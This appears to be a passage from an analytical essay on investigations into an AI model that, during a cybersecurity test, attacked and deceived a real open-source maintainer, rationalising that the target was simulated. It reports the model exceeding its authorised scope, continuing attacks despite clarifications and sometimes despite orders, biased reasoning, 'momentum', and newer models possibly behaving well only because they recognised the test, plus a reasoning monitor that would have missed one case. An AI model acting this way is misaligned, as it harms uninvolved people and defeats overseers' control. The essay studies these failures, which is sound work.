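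iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* puts the total at 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 runs with seven models, 17 of them by Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs. The attack on the maintainer was the most serious.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), written for the Institute, concluded in October that the model had probably engaged in "motivated reasoning". On this account, the model wrongly decided that its way of completing the task was acceptable, when it should have weighed the evidence. If we accept the functional view of motives, we can check this diagnosis with the same questions we asked about the founder.

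### The experiment

A model can take in only so much text at once, so on a long task it periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took a summary from the point where Mythos 5 was about to go ahead with the attack. They first replaced misleading words, since the model had called real people "personas". They then added as many as 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer's account was much older than the exercise, that it was not among the authorised targets, and that the attack would affect real people.

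They ran ten models 25 times each with every even number of clarifications from 0 to 16, for 225 runs per model. A simulator with no internet access made up the output of the models' commands, so nobody was at risk. In separate runs, they asked the models whether the attack would harm a real person, whether it was within the scope of the test, and whether the maintainer was real. Claude Opus 5 classified the results and counted preparing an attack as continuing it.

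When given all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. But after about four clarifications, it answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope.

The researchers then added a section that told the model outright not to attack. The model still continued in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 per cent, but it is clearly far below the rate without that instruction.

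### Did the model lack the information?

In the original test, nobody had told Mythos 5 that the maintainer was a stranger. But the model had found the project by searching for words that matched the theme of the exercise, so it could have known how weak the connection was.

The model had also considered whether GitHub, the website that hosted the project, was real. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes reasoning in which the model at first ruled out one approach because it would cause real-world harm. Later it wrote, "This is happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine", and carried on.

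Despite this apparent confession, the model could have known that GitHub was real and still thought that the maintainer was not, because a test designer could create a fictional maintainer on the real site. The clarifications addressed this possibility directly, and the model kept attacking. Missing information may therefore explain part of the original incident, but it cannot explain the runs with 16 clarifications.

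A bias can also create ignorance. When the model summarised its work, it called the maintainer a "persona", turning a guess into a description, and then worked from that description. The founder would do something similar if she wrote "unreliable test" on a folder, threw away the report inside and later read only the label.

### Were the mistakes all in one direction?

Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid and counted how often models used them when asked whether the maintainer was real. All 15 were arguments that the maintainer was simulated.

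The most common one, in 90 per cent of responses, concerned a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Mythos 5 took the file as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent planted by the test's designers, although a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. In 34 per cent, the model argued that the exercise had to be solvable and that its designers must therefore control the maintainer. That argument assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution, which was the point in question. In 12 per cent, it thought that dates in 2026 showed that the environment was artificial, but the year was in fact 2026.

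If these mistakes had been random, some should have favoured "real". All 15 favoured "simulated", but they are weaker evidence than 15 independent mistakes would be, because a model that has already settled on "simulated" will give reasons for that answer, good or bad. The researchers also drew up the list from invalid arguments they had noticed. They knew that the maintainer was real, and it is easy to overlook a bad argument for a true conclusion. It would be better to have people who did not know the answer grade arguments on both sides.

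I also think the argument about the file may have some value, unlike the circular argument. Suppose that 90 per cent of planted AI maintainers would have such a file and 30 per cent of real small projects do. The file would then have a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of "planted", which is weak evidence, though the model treated it as much stronger.

The way the model classified different people is better evidence of a double standard. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), Mythos 5 described the project's maintainers as part of the simulation but other users in the same conversation as real. Only the maintainers had to be simulated for the attack to be acceptable. The model might have had an honest reason to separate them, since a designer could place simulated targets among real bystanders. But when asked, it mostly gave the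 reasons on the list.

### Could a high prior explain it?

Mythos 5 may have learned from many exercises that the targets it meets are nearly always simulated. Suppose that it began with a probability of 0.99 that the maintainer was, which is odds of 99 to 1. It then reads a note saying that the maintainer is a real person, and suppose such a note is 19 times as probable if this is true as if it is false:

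odds that the maintainer is simulated = 99 × (1/19) ≈ 5.2

The probability is still about 0.84. A second note of the same strength, from an independent source, would lower it to about 0.21. The 16 clarifications were not independent, because they all appeared in one summary, and a summary that is wrong about one thing may be wrong about others. So a high prior could explain why the model needed several clarifications before its answers changed.

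The prior does not excuse the attack. At 0.84, the model would still have had about a one-in-six chance of harming a stranger, and it should have required much more certainty before risking such serious harm. The prior also does not explain why the model kept attacking even though, when given the same notes, it usually answered that a real person would be harmed.

Another experiment is even harder to explain by a prior. In the 25 runs with all the clarifications, Järviniemi and colleagues questioned Mythos 5 after every turn. As the attack went on, it said more often that the maintainer was simulated, and it used more of the invalid arguments. They also gave Opus 5 the results of Mythos 5's commands, without its reasoning, and asked whether they were evidence for or against a link between the maintainer and the exercise. Opus 5 judged that the results counted against a link in 18 runs, made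 no difference in 6, and supported a link in only 1.

The model became surer of a claim while most of the incoming evidence was against it, which should not have happened whatever its prior. This is the best evidence in the study that something besides a prior affected its confidence, but the cause need not be a motive. Each turn added more of the model's own text treating the maintainer as a legitimate target, and the model may simply have stayed consistent with that text. An experimenter could check by having the model spend the same number of turns on unrelated work before asking it again.

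A general habit of calling things simulated does not fit the evidence very well either. In a larger set of simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 described the internet services it reached as real more often than as simulated in its reasoning.

### Does the bias disappear when nothing depends on the answer?

Järviniemi and colleagues did not test this. When they asked about the maintainer, the answer no longer determined what happened next, but the model had just read notes describing its own half-finished attack, so asking at that point did not remove whatever interest it had in the answer.

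The closest experiment concerns an earlier incident, which Anthropic analysed in September. Mythos 5 had reached real systems from a test that should have had no internet access. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the results of single commands, without the rest of the task. These copies were much more likely to see signs of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the incident.

This resembles asking an engineer with no stake in the launch to read the laboratory's report. But the fresh copies didn't just lack a task to finish. They also hadn't seen the instructions, which wrongly said that the test had no internet access, so they lacked a good reason to expect a simulation. To isolate the task's effect, an experimenter would have to keep that statement and remove only the task.

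### Did the reasoning affect what the model did?

The results give some reason to doubt that the model attacked because it had persuaded itself that the target was simulated. As the number of clarifications rose, Mythos 5's answers about harm changed a great deal, but its behaviour hardly changed. Across the models that attacked, explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems appeared in only 11 to 57 per cent of attacking runs. In the other runs, the model had no objection to explain away. Anthropic found something similar in the earlier incident, where Mythos 5 several times responded to signs that it was on the real internet by noting that its next step would work either way.

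So the justifications may have been rationalisations that made no difference to the attack. The model would then be more like the salesman who sells the heater without caring whether it is safe than like a founder who has talked herself into thinking it is. The Institute uses one term, but Anthropic distinguishes "biased reasoning", the slanted treatment of evidence, from "recklessness", the willingness to continue despite possible harm. I find two terms more useful for a diagnosis because a model could have either fault without the other.

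The model may instead have failed to connect the new facts with its plan. Its notes still contained a ranked list of next steps, most of which continued the attack. Infobae reports that when Anthropic warned the model about harm to real people before the attack began, it started the attack in 13 per cent of replays, down from 83 per cent. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2 per cent of replays, and explicit evidence that the developers were real raised this only to 5 per cent. Anthropic calls this "momentum" and thinks the model's own progress notes convinced it that its approach was sound.

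The theory that a wish to finish the task distorted the model's reading of the evidence does not easily explain momentum, because the model had the same task before and after the attack began. One of the 16 clarifications, that the attack would not get the model to the hidden data it had to find, is also a problem for the theory. A reasoner who wanted only to finish should have welcomed that information and tried something else.

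On the other hand, the model obeyed the order not to attack in 22 of 25 runs, so it could find a new line in its notes and act on it. Perhaps an order is easier to follow than a fact, because the model has to work out how a fact affects its plan. The model also seems to have taken account of practical obstacles. When Mythos 5 failed to complete an attack in the larger set of scenarios, its reasoning mostly cited such obstacles rather than harm or scope. But it usually discovered them when a command failed, which is harder to overlook than a sentence in a summary. For a fairer comparison, an experimenter could put both kinds of fact in the notes, some about a step that would hurt someone and others about a step that would not work. If the model took account only of the second kind, poor integration of context would not be enough to explain its behaviour.

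### How other models compared

Järviniemi and colleagues argue that Mythos 5 did not make these mistakes through lack of ability, because it gave invalid justifications more often than less capable Anthropic models. This is evidence against simple incompetence, but a more capable model may also be better at thinking of arguments, and a model that correctly says the maintainer is real has no reason to argue otherwise. It would be fairer to compare only responses that reached the same wrong conclusion.

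The larger evaluation put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios, several times each, and recorded how often they went as far as trying to deliver an attack on somebody outside the test:

| Model | Runs | Attempted to deliver an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
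| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

These figures measure attacks, not biased reasoning, and they are not all directly comparable. Opus 4.8 ran out of space for text in 153 of its 200 runs, so it might have attacked more often with more space. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated. The later Anthropic models look much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that somebody was testing their alignment (whether they would act as intended), a suspicion Mythos 5 raised in only 2 per cent of runs. The newer models may have improved, or they may have behaved well because they recognised the test.

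In the replay of the original incident, six of the seven models in the main comparison, all except Opus 5.5, often continued the attack in circumstances where they said it would harm real people. When the question was just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour. The inconsistency is therefore not unique to Mythos 5, though how widespread it looks depends on how the question is worded.

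### Anthropic's response

In July, Anthropic said that in its own earlier incidents, Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and admitted that it had relied too heavily on Claude's statements about its beliefs. An investigator would make the same mistake by taking the founder's word for why she trusted her heater.

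Anthropic stressed that in the Institute's incident Mythos 5 had pursued no goals of its own and had stayed focused on the assigned task throughout. But it called the model's deception of a real person a severe form of dishonesty that it had not seen in its internal evaluations. It also said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, The Indian Express reports. In September, Anthropic had found that its live monitors reliably caught behaviour like that in the earlier incidents. However, one kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the earlier case involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated.

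The two organisations also differ somewhat over the cause. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusions help them complete tasks, regardless of the evidence. They acknowledge that their evidence for this is indirect, because they had no information about the training. Anthropic had that information and found examples of biased reasoning in records of reinforcement learning, the stage at which developers reward a model's successful outputs. These examples did not become more frequent as training went on, which counts against the simplest version of the Institute's theory, in which each round of rewards strengthens the habit. The model may still have acquired the habit earlier. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment training reduced the bias.

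### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Nobody has yet published a reversed-answer test of Mythos 5 for this kind of case. In the Institute's experiments, "simulated" was always the answer that would make the attack acceptable, so a wish to continue would produce the same mistakes as a plain tendency to say "simulated".

To separate them, an experimenter could give the model three versions of a harmless task, all with the same evidence about who owns an account. The first two would involve contacting the owner, but the rules would let the model contact only simulated people in one and only real people in the other. In the third, the model could finish the task without contacting anyone and would just record its opinion. In every version, the model would first state the probability that the owner was simulated.

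| Explanation | Only simulated people allowed | Only real people allowed | Nothing depends on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| It favours whatever lets it finish | Estimate too high | Estimate too low | No consistent error |
| It has a high prior, or a habit of saying "simulated" | Estimate high | Equally high | Equally high |
| It fails to integrate its notes | Changing the notes has little effect | The same | The same |

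The experimenter could test whether the justifications matter by replacing them with a fair assessment partway through a simulated attack. The same check would suit Howe and Carroll's models. Testing for momentum requires a further variation, in which the notes say that a different agent began the attack. If Mythos 5 then stopped more readily, it would seem to have been defending its own earlier actions, not just following the plan in the notes.

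The reversed version would also help with a problem in all of these experiments. A program produced everything the model saw in the Institute's replays, including the maintainer, so a model that says the maintainer was simulated may have noticed something true. In just 9 per cent of the replays, Mythos 5 considered whether the results of its commands were simulated, and the other models, except GPT-6 Astra, also rarely did so. Seeing through the simulation should raise a model's estimate by about the same amount whichever people it may contact, so subtracting one estimate from the other would remove the effect.
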